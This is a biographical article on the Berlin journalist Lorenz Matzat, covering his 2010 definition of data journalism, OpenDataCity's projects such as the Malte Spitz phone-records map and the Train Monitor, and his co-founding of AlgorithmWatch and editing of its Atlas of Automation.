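# Lorenz Matzat: from German data journalism to co-founding AlgorithmWatch

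## His route into journalism and his 2010 definition of data journalism

Lorenz Matzat is a journalist and software entrepreneur from Berlin, according to the funding programme Journalismgrants (*Lorenz Matzat*). In 2010 he published an early German definition of data-driven journalism, or data journalism, as reporting that analyses machine-readable data with software and publishes the result, ideally with the data, often as an interactive graphic. A year later he co-founded OpenDataCity, a data journalism agency. AlgorithmWatch's page *Lorenz Matzat (he/him)* also lists him as a co-founder and shareholder of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that examines software which makes or prepares decisions about people. His career has moved from using software for reporting to treating it as a subject reporters should investigate.

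### Early work and open data

Little is on record about how Matzat started in journalism. His speaker biography for the free-software conference SFSCON, *Lorenz Matzat*, mentions a degree in political science, freelance journalism and work in adult education, but gives no university, newspaper or year. He was still teaching in 2011, when the media journalist Ulrike Langer introduced him as a freelance journalist and media trainer in *Daten rücken in den Fokus*, an article for the trade magazine *Fachjournalist* (Langer, 2011).

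The same biography says Matzat blogged about open data and data journalism for several German platforms. By 2011 he was editor of the Open Data Blog at Zeit Online, the website of the weekly *Die Zeit*, according to the Online Journalism Blog, which ran a guest post by him. He also wrote at datenjournalist.de, the address Langer printed beside Matzat's name.

Open data is data that anyone may use, process and republish. Matzat's definition first appeared with the Open Data Network. In the programme for Netzwerk Recherche's journalists' conference, *nr-Jahreskonferenz 2011* (2011), the network's co-founder Daniel Dietrich described it as a non-profit group that campaigned to open up public sector information. Matzat was also a founder, according to *Lorenz Matzat*, Anne Helmond's notes on a talk he gave in Amsterdam in August 2010. He told his audience that Germany had no counterpart to data.gov,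 the American government's data portal, and that the data its authorities did release was coarse and not machine-readable. Volunteers were filling the gap by using software to copy data from government websites and building applications with it.

One application Matzat named was Offener Haushalt ("open budget"), which showed the federal budget as nested rectangles sized by amount. It covered about 7,000 items, each with its own web address so online reports could link to it. Matzat compared such applications to weather stations that measure political temperature and pressure. Journalists could look for stories in the data and in how people used the applications. He thought media companies should sponsor or build them.

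### From Holovaty's fire to a definition

The Open Data Network published Matzat's article in German on 13 April 2010. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, published Ariane Missuweit's English translation on 9 March 2011 as *Trying to define data driven journalism*. Matzat wrote that the term had been spreading online since 2009, and he used the Datablog, which *The Guardian* had started in March 2009, as its main reference. He traced the idea to a 2006 essay by Adrian Holovaty, an American journalist and programmer, *A fundamental way newspaper sites need to change*.

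Holovaty, who then worked for washingtonpost.com, complained that newspapers collect structured information and then destroy the structure. A reporter covering a local fire notes the date, the place, the victims, the fire station and the time the crew took to arrive. The reporter then puts all of it into an article, "a big blob of text", and a computer can no longer sort or compare the facts. Holovaty wanted each fact in its own database field. Because every fire has the same attributes, readers could then compare each fire with all the others. With a few years of such records, anyone could check whether crews reach one district more slowly than another.

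His best evidence came from a newspaper website in Lawrence, Kansas. His team had the local weathermen enter temperatures and sky conditions in separate fields, only because the page design showed them in different colours. Months later, the team was building pages for children's baseball games, which rain often stopped, and needed only ten minutes to add the forecast to every game page.

Matzat retold Holovaty's fire example and drew from it the idea of an event database that would support research in the newsroom and supply a map that readers could filter. In his own definition, Matzat was thinking mostly of data sets that already exist, often held by public authorities, whereas Holovaty was writing about records that a newsroom creates in its daily work.

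Matzat conceded that journalists had always worked with statistics, and that computer-assisted reporting, the use of computers to analyse records for a story, had been standard for decades. Tiina Rajamäki's 2012 study *Datenjournalismus* gives a well-known American example, in which the reporter Elliot Jaspin used computer analysis to show which school bus drivers had broken drink-driving laws. A newspaper can print such a finding as an ordinary article without showing the computer analysis. Matzat thought data journalism was new because it combined the research with its form of publication.

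In his account, software first links and analyses one or more machine-readable data sets and reveals a connection that was not evident before. The journalist then presents it as a static or interactive graphic, explains the context and the origin of the data, and ideally releases the data set as well. Text, audio or video can serve as commentary. He suggested asking readers to help with material that software cannot handle, such as hundreds of thousands of e-mails. *The Guardian* had done this with the expenses claims of British members of Parliament. According to Langer, that collection held almost half a million documents, and the readers' response made the paper's further coverage possible.

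### What Matzat asked of journalists

Journalists who work this way have to show their sources, so readers can check and reuse the data. Matzat pointed to science, where researchers improve peer review by publishing their databases along with their results. By "source" he evidently meant the data set, but he made no exception for a leak whose release would expose the person behind it. This omission matters because the same article lists obtaining data not meant for the public among a data journalist's skills and cites WikiLeaks as proof of what data can do for investigations.

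The science journalist Christiane Schulzki-Haddouti, whom Langer interviewed, had a more practical reservation about releasing raw data. Such data are full of duplicates and clashing formats, and releasing them is useful only if readers can work with them. She favoured publishing the files after someone had cleaned them.

Matzat also wanted journalists to master the technical side of the web, including scraping, the automatic extraction of data from web pages. If they could not, he thought newsrooms should hire programmers. The German pioneers in Langer's article considered confident use of a spreadsheet far more important than programming. Jens Weinreich, an interviewee of Langer's who investigates corruption in sport, doubted that either skill would help him much. He said an Excel file was of no immediate use for proving bribery in the award of the 2018 and 2022 football World Cups, as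 he needed documents that somebody wanted to keep secret. His objection suggests that the method does not suit every investigation, but it does not refute Matzat, who had claimed only that the role of some journalists would change.

### Charts, maps and "machine journalism"

Newspapers printed charts long before anyone spoke of data journalism, and Matzat did not want his definition to include all of them. He counted a static chart to the extent that it met his other criteria, such as publication of the data source. He counted interactive graphics in any case, and gave the example of the mashup map, which lays data from one source over a map from another.

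A dossier that Zeit Online published in September 2010 meets nearly all of Matzat's criteria for data journalism. Its reporters documented 137 people killed by right-wing violence in Germany between 1990 and 2010, while the official count was 47. An interactive map with a timeline shows the places of the attacks accumulating year by year until they cover the country. The details of all 137 cases were in an open online table that other media could also use. The dossier fits Matzat's criteria less well in how it began, because there was no finished data set for software to analyse. Reporters found the gap between 47 and 137 by building the data set case by case, and software then showed the pattern in space and time. In this respect the dossier is closer to Holovaty's example of fires than to Matzat's linking of existing data.

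Suppose a newspaper printed the same two figures, 47 and 137, as a bar chart. The chart alone would be an ordinary infographic. If the newspaper also released the table and explained how its reporters had counted, readers could check every death behind the higher figure, and the chart would meet most of the definition. Whether a static graphic qualifies therefore depends on whether its data are open. Oddly, Matzat did not apply this condition to maps. He would have accepted a map whose publisher kept the data closed, even though readers could click around it but verify little.

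Matzat was also unsure whether one could still speak of journalism when automated web tools retrieve, process and reproduce databases without a journalist taking part. Some people counted TheyWorkForYou, a site by the British organisation mySociety that makes the record of Parliament searchable, as data journalism. Matzat asked where an information service ends and reporting begins, and wrote, "Maybe the term here should be 'machine journalism'".

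Newspaper people had asked Holovaty a similar question whenever he proposed publishing databases. He dismissed it as academic, because what mattered to him was whether the information was useful and helped people understand the world. Matzat cared more about the boundary, but his criteria do not settle where it lies. Rajamäki gives the weather forecast on a website as a classic, simple example of data journalism. If the forecast is an interactive map, it qualifies under Matzat's rule for graphics, but his doubt about automation would put it under the other name.

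StatMonkey, a program Langer describes, is an even harder case. Students at Northwestern University near Chicago wrote it to assemble complete match reports from stock phrases, with no journalist involved. In 2011 it was only a study project. Matzat was thinking of software that reproduces databases, but his question also applies to StatMonkey, which produced articles. In both cases people chose the data and wrote the rules, and whether we call the result journalism depends largely on whether we count that as editorial work.

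### Later versions of the definition

In October 2011 the definition of data journalism came up on a mailing list for data journalists. Nicolas Kayser-Bril was revising the Wikipedia entries on the field and wanted to merge computer-assisted reporting with data-driven journalism. In his reply, *Defining datajournalism* (2011), Matzat proposed a shorter test. The data had to play "a main role" in the finished piece, either as the database behind an application or as the subject of the story. Merely containing some figures, as most articles do, did not make an article data journalism. He thought it "best" to publish the raw data alongside the piece. He also asked whether computer-assisted reporting counted as data journalism, but did not answer the question.

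This version handles the bar chart better. A chart counts as data journalism if it is itself the story, even if it isn't interactive, but not if it only decorates an article about something else. The drawback is that openness, which determined whether static work counted in 2010, became only a recommendation.

Matzat kept the shorter definition in his book *Datenjournalismus. Methode einer digitalen Welt* ("Data journalism: method of a digital world"), which UVK published in 2016. The book calls data journalism a format in which one or more data sets play an essential role and whose product is normally published digitally. The library service centre hbz's record *Datenjournalismus* (2023) dates the first edition to 1 July 2016. The book is a beginner's guide of about a hundred pages that covers file formats, obtaining, checking and cleaning data, and then design and publication.

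In a review headed *Lorenz Matzat*, Schützeneder (2017) recommended Matzat's 2016 book *Datenjournalismus* for its practical, step-by-step approach and for taking away the fear of mathematics. He found the pages on the definition rather loveless and wanted an account of the genre's limits and dangers. A review in the media-education journal merz, *Matzat, Lorenz (2016). Datenjournalismus*, was more favourable and came close to calling the book a set of instructions. Matzat later co-edited *Daten und KI im Journalismus* (Elmer and Matzat, 2024), a handbook on data and artificial intelligence in journalism.

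### How far German newsrooms had come by 2013

Data journalism was hardly a profession when Matzat wrote his article. Langer estimated in 2011 that about a dozen journalists and programmers in Germany worked on it intensively. Nobody taught it systematically, and the Henri-Nannen-Schule, a journalism school, was only then setting up courses. Zeit Online and the Berlin daily *taz* each ran a blog on open data, and *taz* had published an interactive application showing the noise residents could expect from Berlin's planned airport. Most examples were local, and their makers relied largely on free tools.

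In the spring of 2012 Rajamäki interviewed journalists at *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Zeit Online, *taz* and OpenDataCity who worked with data every day. She found the field changing so fast that she warned readers to keep the date of her study in mind. Her interviewees described data journalism differently from Matzat. Sascha Venohr of Zeit Online called it an additional way to tell stories. Stefan Plöchinger, editor-in-chief of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s website, stressed new possibilities for research, and Reiner Metzger of *taz* stressed the quantity of material, such as 60,000 secret e-mails from far-right parties. None of these three short definitions includes releasing the data, although Zeit Online had done so in 2010.

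These were national titles, whereas regional papers mostly had smaller staffs and no time for large data projects, as Patrick Rösing (2013) explained in *Datenjournalismus und Computer Assisted Reporting in regionalen Medien*, a master's thesis at the Fachhochschule Kiel. He found almost no German research on the subject, and he chose not to measure how common the practice was because the figures might have been out of date by the time he finished. So there is no reliable count for these years, only Langer's estimate and a handful of interviews. Rösing advised regional editors to free up working time or create at least part-time posts, and to bring in outside specialists where their own staff could not do the work.

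## OpenDataCity, Lokaler and the interactive applications

When Rösing advised regional editors to bring in outside specialists, Matzat had already built a business supplying them. Newspapers and broadcasters had often told him that they weren't ready to start a data journalism unit but would happily pay somebody else to do the work, so he and a partner founded OpenDataCity. He gives this explanation in *Our Stories Come As Code*, a chapter of *The Data Journalism Handbook*, a multi-author manual for reporters edited by Gray, Bounegru and Chambers. The web version names no author, but the printed edition (2012) has Matzat's name under the text. He wrote the chapter as "we", for the agency, and parts of it read like a sales pitch.

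In the chapter, Matzat dated the agency's founding to towards the end of 2010. The author's note under his *Guest post* (2011) gives the beginning of 2011, and his SFSCON biography gives 2011. Perhaps the founders started work a few weeks before they registered a company. The note and the biography each mention one unnamed partner. This was most likely Marco Maas, who signed *Wie Daten Geschichten erzählen*, a March 2014 paper, as the agency's managing partner. But he could have joined later, and he is not recorded as a founder.

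When Matzat wrote the chapter, the agency had three people, two with journalism backgrounds and one who knew code and visualisation, plus a handful of freelancers. In twelve months it had completed four projects with newspapers and sold training and advice. As far as Matzat knew, no other company in Germany specialised exclusively in data journalism.

Their first application, made for *taz*, was an interactive noise map of Berlin's new airport that combined draft flight routes with noise studies. Aisch and Matzat (2013) explained in *Fluglärmkarte BER* that the subject suited *taz* because air traffic control hadn't finished planning the routes, so the story would stay current for at least another year, and because noise was likely to matter in Berlin's state election in autumn 2011. Each new draft would have made a printed map obsolete, so the application had to accept new routes and studies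 as they appeared.

### How Malte Spitz got his records

Around 1 February 2011, Zeit Online asked Matzat what he could do with a spreadsheet of Malte Spitz's mobile phone records. Spitz was a Green Party politician who campaigned for privacy. A 2008 German law required telephone companies with more than 10,000 customers to keep six months of data on all calls, messages and connections, as Sean (2012) recalled in *Die Zeit Uses Six Months of Mobile Data to Profile Green Politician*, on the blog of the security company F-Secure.

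Spitz described his dispute with Deutsche Telekom in the Deutsche Welle interview *Private calls revealed* (2011). He first asked for his data in June 2009 and got no answer. After a second letter citing German privacy law, the company sent only basic details such as his name and address. He sued in August, and the lawyers exchanged letters for months. In March 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the retention law and ordered the deletion of all the stored data. Telekom settled a few days later and gave Spitz his records for the previous six months.

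When the map appeared at the end of February 2011, German companies no longer had to collect such data, but the government was debating a new version of the law, and most other EU countries still had their own. Spitz wanted people to see what they would be agreeing to.

### From 35,831 rows to a moving dot

Matzat's first idea was to retell a single day, but when he looked more closely at the data he found "not much to tell", because the locations were too vague. The print edition of *Die Zeit* took up the idea, using the day of a rally against data retention in September 2009. For the website, he proposed an interactive map with a timeline of the whole period, and he hired the programmer Michael Kreil to work on it with him. Kreil came up with the calendar below the map, which lets readers jump to any hour of any day. The two needed 12 to 14 working days between them, including a week to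 build the application.

Venohr writes in *The Tell-All Telephone* that the spreadsheet had 35,831 rows, one for each time the phone had transferred information. Maas later spoke of 60,000 records, but no other account matches that figure. Each row showed a position, the time and whether Spitz was calling, texting or using the internet, but not which web page he had open. Every mast has three antennas, each covering 120 degrees, and Matzat and Kreil worked out that the saved position indicated the direction from the mast in which the phone was connecting. They matched this with a state agency's map of the masts and could then place the phone on a Google map.

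Venohr misleadingly calls this triangulation, which normally means taking bearings from at least two known points and finding where they cross. Each row had only one mast and one direction, so the phone could have been anywhere in a wedge as long as the antenna's reach.

Venohr also wrote that the team could give Spitz's position for each of the 260,640 minutes in the 181 days. The number of minutes is right (181 × 24 × 60 = 260,640), but there were far fewer records:

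260,640 minutes ÷ 35,831 records ≈ 7.3 minutes per record

At most about 14% of the minutes had their own record, and the team had to calculate positions for the others from the surrounding records. Matzat was more careful than Venohr and said they had a position for about 80% of the period, which leaves gaps totalling about 36 days. Within that 80%, the average interval between records falls to just under six minutes. The trail is still dense, but the summary of Spitz's talk *Your phone company is watching* (2012) overstates this by calling it "nearly minute-by-minute".

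The calculated minutes are sometimes easy to spot. Matzat mentioned that Spitz occasionally moved at more than 300 miles an hour, when he was flying. Presumably the phone connected before take-off and again after landing, and the software calculated his positions in between.

The team added Spitz's public tweets and blog entries to show what he was doing in these places. Venohr thought an investigator watching a suspect would probably do the same. Zeit Online also released the raw data as an online spreadsheet, so the project met the standard of openness Matzat had set in 2010.

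The names and numbers of the people Spitz had been in contact with are missing. Venohr presented this as Zeit Online's decision, made to protect them and Spitz. But Matzat wrote that T-Mobile, Telekom's mobile phone business, had deleted this information, and Spitz told Deutsche Welle that under the settlement he never received it. Matzat and Spitz were closer to the data and their accounts agree, so Zeit Online probably never had the information. Either way, the map shows less than the law made possible, because the authorities could have had the contacts as well.

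### What the map could prove

A record proves that Spitz's phone used a certain antenna at a certain time. If he had the phone with him, the records show fairly reliably which city he was in and when he travelled between cities. The long pauses allow a reasonable guess at his sleeping hours. The records cannot show which building he was in or whom he met there. Matzat warned that in Berlin the dot might stay still for hours while Spitz was moving around within the area of one antenna.

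Spitz thought the data was more precise, to within 50 to 150 metres in big cities and a couple of hundred metres elsewhere. He didn't say how he got these figures, and he had a political reason to stress precision. Matzat also had reason to exaggerate, since he was describing his own successful project, but he called the locations inexact, so his judgement seems safer. Still, Spitz said the map reminded him of events he had forgotten attending, so even coarse positions can be revealing when there are enough of them.

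Spitz's phone produced so many records because it went online every ten minutes or so to fetch e-mails and tweets. Matzat said this was lucky for the project. Somebody who used a phone only for a few calls a day would have produced far fewer records. This hardly mattered for the debate over the law, because more and more people were going online with their phones.

Matzat believed that data journalism should give readers an environment in which they do their own research and "finally make up their own minds". Readers could choose the day and the hour, but Maas later pointed out a detail of the design that works against this aim. A line runs ahead of the dot, as though Big Brother already knew where Spitz was about to go. Maas found this acceptable on a journalistic site, but he admitted that it is an interpretation that people don't notice at first glance. The suggestion is also false, because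 the phone company recorded where Spitz had been and could not see where he was going.

The application drew a large audience, with so many visitors from abroad that Zeit Online added an English version 20 days after the German one. *The New York Times* ran an article about Spitz and the map, and soon afterwards two US senators wrote to the four main American carriers to ask about their data retention. Matzat saw the letter as a direct effect of the project, which is plausible given the order of events. The application won a Grimme Online Award and a Lead Award in Germany. In September 2011 it won an award from the American Online News Association, the first for a German news website. The Goethe-Institut's *Data Journalism* counts it among the best-known German projects of its kind.

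The work also left Matzat with a question about money. Zeit Online normally commissioned an application from an agency or built it in-house, but this time he and Kreil had done most of the concept, research, design and programming, so it was unclear who owned the result. He regarded the application as an article written in code and wanted guidelines on rights, at least for freelancers.

### The Train Monitor

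For *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the agency built the Zugmonitor, or Train Monitor, which showed the delays of Germany's long-distance trains in real time. A scraper copied the information from the German railway's website every minute or so, and after some months the archive held hundreds of thousands of rows. Readers could also search the earlier months, and programmers could fetch the data through an interface. The newspaper put the records from 2 October 2011 to 1 March 2012 online for anyone to query or download. The blog post *German train monitor provides access to train delay data* (2012) explained how to load the records into the statistics program R, and gave delays by station as an example.

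Matzat presented the project with Plöchinger of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at the Berlin conference re:publica. The announcement, re:publica's *Zugmonitor* (2012), promised to cover which trains often run late and what the structural problems are. An archive can show which trains are often late and where delays are concentrated, provided the railway reports its own delays honestly, since the scraper had no other source. To find out why, a reporter would still have to ask about track, staff and timetables.

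### What Matzat promised publishers

In his chapter Matzat advised publishers to invest in long-term attention, because people often forget a scoop after a few days. He argued that data projects do not date, since a newsroom can keep adding material and can use the application for its own reporting. The noise map supports his argument. He and *taz* had expected about a year of public interest, but then the airport's opening was delayed enormously, which nobody on the project had foreseen. The phone map, by contrast, could not be updated, because Spitz's records ended in February 2010. It lasted because it made its point so well, and Maas was still opening with it in 2014. The Train Monitor could stay current only as long as somebody maintained the scraper, which may break whenever the railway redesigns its website. Matzat did not include the cost of such upkeep in his argument.

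He also suggested that publishers who feared competitors would profit from their investment could keep some features or data for internal use. This is hard to reconcile with the openness he had asked for in 2010. Apparently he was willing to give up some openness to get a project approved.

Matzat also argued that code written for one project can be reused in another, so the next might take half the time. This is plausible for maps and timelines, but less so for a scraper that fits only one website. The figure cannot be checked, because he reported his working time only for the phone map.

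Matzat's boldest claim was that data journalism pays for itself. Publishers already spend money on search engine optimisation and search advertising, and he thought a good data project would bring them the same attention for less. But he gave no prices. The agency's greatest success, two weeks of work that led to an article in *The New York Times*, was certainly good value, but it is a poor guide to what an average project earns.

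LobbyPlag, a later project of the agency, received excellent publicity but led to little of the independent research for which Matzat had wanted to build such applications. Nothing on record links Matzat to the project itself. The team analysed 30,000 pages of lobby papers on European data protection, compared the lobbyists' demands with the amendments that politicians had submitted, and built a database in which other journalists could look for their own stories. According to Maas, only a fraction did. Most wrote short items announcing the project, and in more than 100 interviews only three journalists questioned the data behind it.

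The agency did well for some years. In July 2014 it agreed a long-term partnership with the non-profit newsroom Correctiv. *Cooperation with OpenDataCity* (Schraven, 2014) explains that Correctiv had reporters to obtain and analyse documents but needed programmers and designers to present them. Maas had by then spent over 140 days in two years teaching basic spreadsheet skills in media companies, and he found almost no ability to read data there. The lack of skills that had led to the founding of OpenDataCity therefore persisted. In 2017 the agency was in Hamburg under the name Datenfreunde GmbH / OpenDataCity, according to Land der Ideen's award entry, *OpenDataCity*. A year later Maas had ten people working with him at Datenfreunde, and the company no longer relied on newspaper applications alone. Dataharvest's *Marco Maas* (2018) lists prototypes for smart speakers alongside data journalism.

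### Lokaler and after

It is unclear when Matzat left OpenDataCity. He signed the *Handbook* chapter for the agency in 2012, and by July 2014 Schraven was calling Maas its head. SFSCON introduced Matzat in an undated biography as founder and managing director of Lokaler UG, a small limited company.

Lokaler offered newspapers and magazines "map-middleware" as an online service. Middleware is software that sits between other programs, here presumably between a publisher's own data and the map on its website. Matzat had mentioned in the *Handbook* that OpenDataCity was planning "a kind of data journalism middleware", and Lokaler looks like a narrower version of that plan. It also follows from his argument about reusable code, because a map service can supply many newsrooms with the same program, while an agency that builds each application to order has to find a new customer for every idea.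 There is no record of how many publishers used Lokaler or for how long.

With a grant from Journalismgrants, Matzat also worked on Expedition ÜberMorgen ("Expedition BeyondTomorrow"), a data-driven website about ways to support sustainable development. The programme describes its stories as constructive, a term journalists use for reporting that looks at possible solutions as well as problems.

In 2017 he published a four-page paper, *Automatisierte Personalisierung im Lokaljournalismus* ("Automated personalisation in local journalism"), in the proceedings of the German computer science society's annual conference. Personalisation software partly determines what each reader sees by selecting or arranging the news, whereas visitors to the phone map or the Train Monitor chose for themselves what to look at.

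## Co-founding AlgorithmWatch, his roles there and his work since 2022

When Matzat published his paper on personalised local news in 2017, he already belonged to a group that was looking at a much wider range of software, from credit scoring to police forecasts. The group grew out of a debate about algorithmic accountability, which means investigating how software with social effects works and making those responsible answer for it. In early 2015, a small international circle of journalists began discussing a report on the subject by the researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos. In his book chapter *AlgorithmWatch*, Spielkamp (2017) recalled that the debate set four people thinking about how to draw public attention to the issue in Europe: the journalist Matthias Spielkamp, the data journalist Matzat, the data scientist Katharina Zweig and the philosopher Lorena Jaume-Palasí.

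In a lecture in September 2025, Spielkamp explained why they wanted a new organisation. The media scholar Bruns (2025) summarised the lecture in *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*. Investigating such software calls for the speed and style of journalism, but newsrooms were finding this work increasingly hard to afford. An organisation funded by foundations could do it with the tools of data journalism. Matzat had founded OpenDataCity for a similar reason, but publishers paid for its work.

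In her slides for the launch, *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, Zweig (2016) listed the founders as Jaume-Palasí, a legal philosopher at the University of Munich; Spielkamp, the founder of the online magazine iRights.info; Matzat, a data journalist and the founder of Lokaler; and herself, an algorithms specialist at the technical university in Kaiserslautern. *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume* (Zweig, 2016), her slides for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, seven weeks later, added that Matzat had been a data journalist from the very beginning and had won a Grimme award. So he brought a reputation and practical experience with data, but how the four divided the work is not known.

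Zweig also had her own plan for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an independent, non-profit body named after the German organisations that inspect cars. It would award seals to algorithms that passed its tests. It would check as few as possible, since she considered most algorithms harmless.

### What the founders demanded

The founding texts are less specific. AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* sets out four activities: watching the effects of automated decisions, explaining them to the public, connecting experts, and helping to develop ideas for making the processes understandable. The demands are in *The ADM Manifesto*, where ADM stood for "algorithmic decision making", which the organisation later changed to "automated decision-making". Matzat shares responsibility for both texts as a founder, but they are unsigned, so nobody can credit him with the wording.

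The manifesto has five theses. The first is that ADM is never neutral. The second is that its creators, who include more people than the developers, are responsible for the results. The third is that outsiders must be able to trace how a system reaches its results, so that democratic control is possible. The fourth is that democratic societies have a duty to ensure this traceability through technology, regulation and suitable oversight bodies. The fifth is that people have to decide how much of their freedom to hand over.

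Zweig's slides help explain the second thesis by showing a long chain of responsibility. Researchers develop a method of analysis, and computer scientists turn it into code. Data scientists then choose a method and select data that companies or institutions have collected. Finally, somebody interprets the result and acts on it. When a bank refuses a loan, the programmer who wrote the sorting method may never have heard of the bank. The manifesto is right not to blame the programmer alone, but it does not specify who in the chain must answer for which mistake.

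### 2016 or 2017?

AlgorithmWatch has given two different years for its founding. It announced its launch on 4 May 2016 (AlgorithmWatch, 2016). The founders presented the manifesto at the re:publica conference, where Matzat had shown the Train Monitor four years earlier, and at first they worked without funding. But in a 2022 press release, AlgorithmWatch wrote that Matzat and Spielkamp had co-founded it in 2017.

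The AlgorithmWatch initiative dates from 2016 and its legal form from 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* gives 2017 as the year AW AlgorithmWatch gGmbH was established, but not the day. The auditor's report on the 2025 accounts, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung's *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026), is consistent with this date. It states that social security inspectors examined the company's records for 2017 to 2020 and mentions no earlier year.

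A gGmbH is a German limited company with charitable status, whose shareholders may not take its profits. Under AlgorithmWatch's charter of 19 January 2023, when Matzat was still a shareholder, the shareholders appoint and dismiss the managing directors and the supervisory board (AlgorithmWatch, 2023). Most decisions need two thirds of the votes, but a change to the charter needs all of them, so Matzat could have blocked one however small his stake was.

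### His posts

At first Matzat ran the company together with Spielkamp. AlgorithmWatch gave only Spielkamp the title of executive director, so Matzat's title is unclear. According to AlgorithmWatch's profile of him, he was later Head of Research & Development until the beginning of 2022. That year the organization, which had started as a project of four unpaid founders, had 25 people in Germany and three in Switzerland.

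These titles don't show which projects were his. Before the 2017 federal election, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched for a set of topics every few hours and sent the results to AlgorithmWatch. The team collected some 8 million data sets and found that participants had received very similar results, although the search terms were generic and the volunteers were not a cross-section of the population. Bruns doesn't name anyone on the team. Matzat may have been involved in the design, since the Train Monitor also collected data automatically at short intervals, but Zweig could just as well have designed it. The *Atlas of Automation* is the only large AlgorithmWatch project that can safely be attributed to Matzat.

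### The Atlas of Automation

AlgorithmWatch presented the *Atlas of Automation* (Matzat, Zielinski and colleagues, 2019) in Berlin on 2 April 2019. The imprint names Matzat as editor and lists seven contributors, including Spielkamp. The Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Mozilla Foundation supported the work. As editor, Matzat was responsible for the whole, but the chapters are unsigned, so he did not necessarily write any given passage.

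AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas of Automation* consists of a database and a report on automated decisions in Germany, arranged by subject. Despite its name, it has no maps. The introduction opens with the example of Wanzer, a small place on the Elbe. After Germany introduced a motorway toll for lorries, navigation software began sending drivers through Wanzer because the detour saved them a few euros and added little time. The residents had to live with the noise and exhaust fumes but had no say in how the software chose its routes.

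According to the Atlas, an ADM system always has four parts:

- a decision-making model;
- algorithms that put the model into practice as software code;
- data sets that the software analyses or learns from;
- the political and economic setting, which includes who develops the system, who buys it and how they use it.

Software that draws school catchment areas in Berlin shows why the definition includes the fourth part, the setting. Matzat and colleagues report that the education authority of the Tempelhof-Schöneberg district has used the Intelligent Zoning Engine since 2017 to draw these areas, which determine where first-year pupils go. The decision model consists of the criteria that officials set, such as the shortest routes to school, and the algorithm looks for the boundaries that best meet them. The data are the children's home addresses, the number of places at each school and demographic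 figures for small groups of buildings. The setting includes the manufacturer, the authority that bought the program and the officials who choose the criteria.

Suppose 25 children start school in each of four blocks, and two schools have 50 places each. Blocks 1 and 2 are mostly poor and nearest to school A, while blocks 3 and 4 are mostly well off and nearest to school B. If officials ask the program only for short routes, it sends all the children from the poorer blocks to school A. If they also ask for a social mix, it might swap blocks 2 and 3. Each school then takes one poorer and one richer block, and 50 children have a longer walk. The code and data are the same in both cases, so someone who examined only those could not predict the result.

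The manufacturer told customers that the program could take socio-economic composition into account. The Atlas concludes that officials could use it to increase or reduce segregation, but gives no evidence that the district did either.

The definition is also broader than the one in the manifesto, which described a sequence of steps ending in an automatic action. Taken literally, the manifesto's definition excludes any system whose results go to a person for the final decision. The Atlas includes software that only prepares decisions, such as DyRiAS, which uses questionnaires that police officers or other case workers fill in to calculate the risk that somebody will commit violence. Swiss television found that it produced many false alarms. The broader definition is better because a person with a wrongly high score may come under suspicion even though a human being takes the next step. The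 mission statement had already covered software that merely predicts what people will do.

### Participation as the test

The Atlas includes only systems, technologies, regulations and actors that hinder or enhance participation (*Teilhabe*), which Matzat's team defined as access to public goods and services and the ability to exercise one's rights. They preferred this term to "discrimination" because it also points to the area of life in which people are disadvantaged. The school program clearly qualifies, since schooling is a public service.

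Wanzer is harder to fit to the Atlas's definition, which says people's participation is limited if they lose access solely because of their sex, sexual orientation, age, religion or world view, origin, health or social status. Wanzer's residents suffered for none of these reasons, but because a convenient road ran through it. The test covers them only because the Atlas also treats a functioning ecosystem as a public good. With this addition, the test excludes very little software. The report covers traffic lights, high-frequency share trading and the diesel engines that Volkswagen had programmed to run more cleanly in tests. The Atlas's test helps to show how much of daily life automation affects, but it is a weak guide to which systems need attention first.

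Some chapters are more useful on this point because they work out what an official success rate means in practice. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, the police and the railway tested face recognition for almost a year and declared it a success, with 80% of the people sought detected and false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80% came from combining the results of three programs. The rate of false alarms was about 0.7%, and 90,000 passengers use the station every day:

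90,000 × 0.007 = 630 false alarms a day

The report rounds this to about 600. Unless hundreds of wanted people pass through the station every day, most of the alarms will be false.

### Recommendations and the database

AlgorithmWatch's launch announcement, *Atlas of Automation* (2019), sets out two of the Atlas's nine recommendations. The first is to regulate traceability instead of demanding more transparency, which on its own helps little with complex software and large amounts of data. Those who use a system should openly document which data it processed and how the procedure worked. In the Berlin case, this would presumably mean publishing the officials' criteria. The second is to enforce the many existing rules, which requires supervisory authorities with enough money and expertise to act before somebody complains.

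The free German-language database had about 150 entries. They covered authorities, companies, laws and technologies as well as software, so the figure is not a count of ADM systems in Germany. Readers could search by product, method, actor or regulation and filter the results by topic. AlgorithmWatch promised to keep expanding the database, but according to a notice on the website, the Atlas is no longer updated and its data are out of date. Matzat had left out the cost of upkeep when he recommended such projects to publishers, and it evidently mattered here too.

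### Leipzig and Polaris

Matzat withdrew from AlgorithmWatch's daily business in March 2022. The press release that reported this gave no reason, but he had been a visiting professor at Leipzig University's Institute of Communication and Media since late 2021 and was also helping to set up Polaris, a Swiss platform for reliable journalism.

Polaris was the idea of Hannes Grassegger, a Swiss reporter who had investigated disinformation. In 2019 he proposed that reliable news should be easier to get than false news. The Philanthropist's *Technology as a driver of media diversity* describes how he first planned a social network for news. Two Swiss funders, the Mercator foundation and the Migros Pioneer Fund, pledged 1.5 million francs, and his team began developing software in mid-2023. After testing and discarding several concepts, they settled on a weekly newsletter with about ten very local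 items. Residents write the reports with a chatbot's help, and a local editor checks them. Grassegger hoped to start 150 such newsletters in Switzerland, Germany and Austria.

Matzat's role is documented only in outline. AlgorithmWatch's profile describes him as an "organizational developer" working on a non-profit journalism project in Switzerland, which must be Polaris. This suggests he helped build the organisation, probably in its early stages. The newsletters came later, and there is no good reason to credit him with them.

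Polaris seems to have been renamed Spatz. European Forum Alpbach's *Hannes Grassegger* introduces Grassegger in 2026 as founder and chief executive of Spatz, a platform for very local media that use AI. Migros' *Spatz* describes a neighbourhood news network that came out of a year of research paid for by the same two funders. Neither mentions Polaris, but the founder, funders and purpose are the same, so a change of name is much more likely than a second project.

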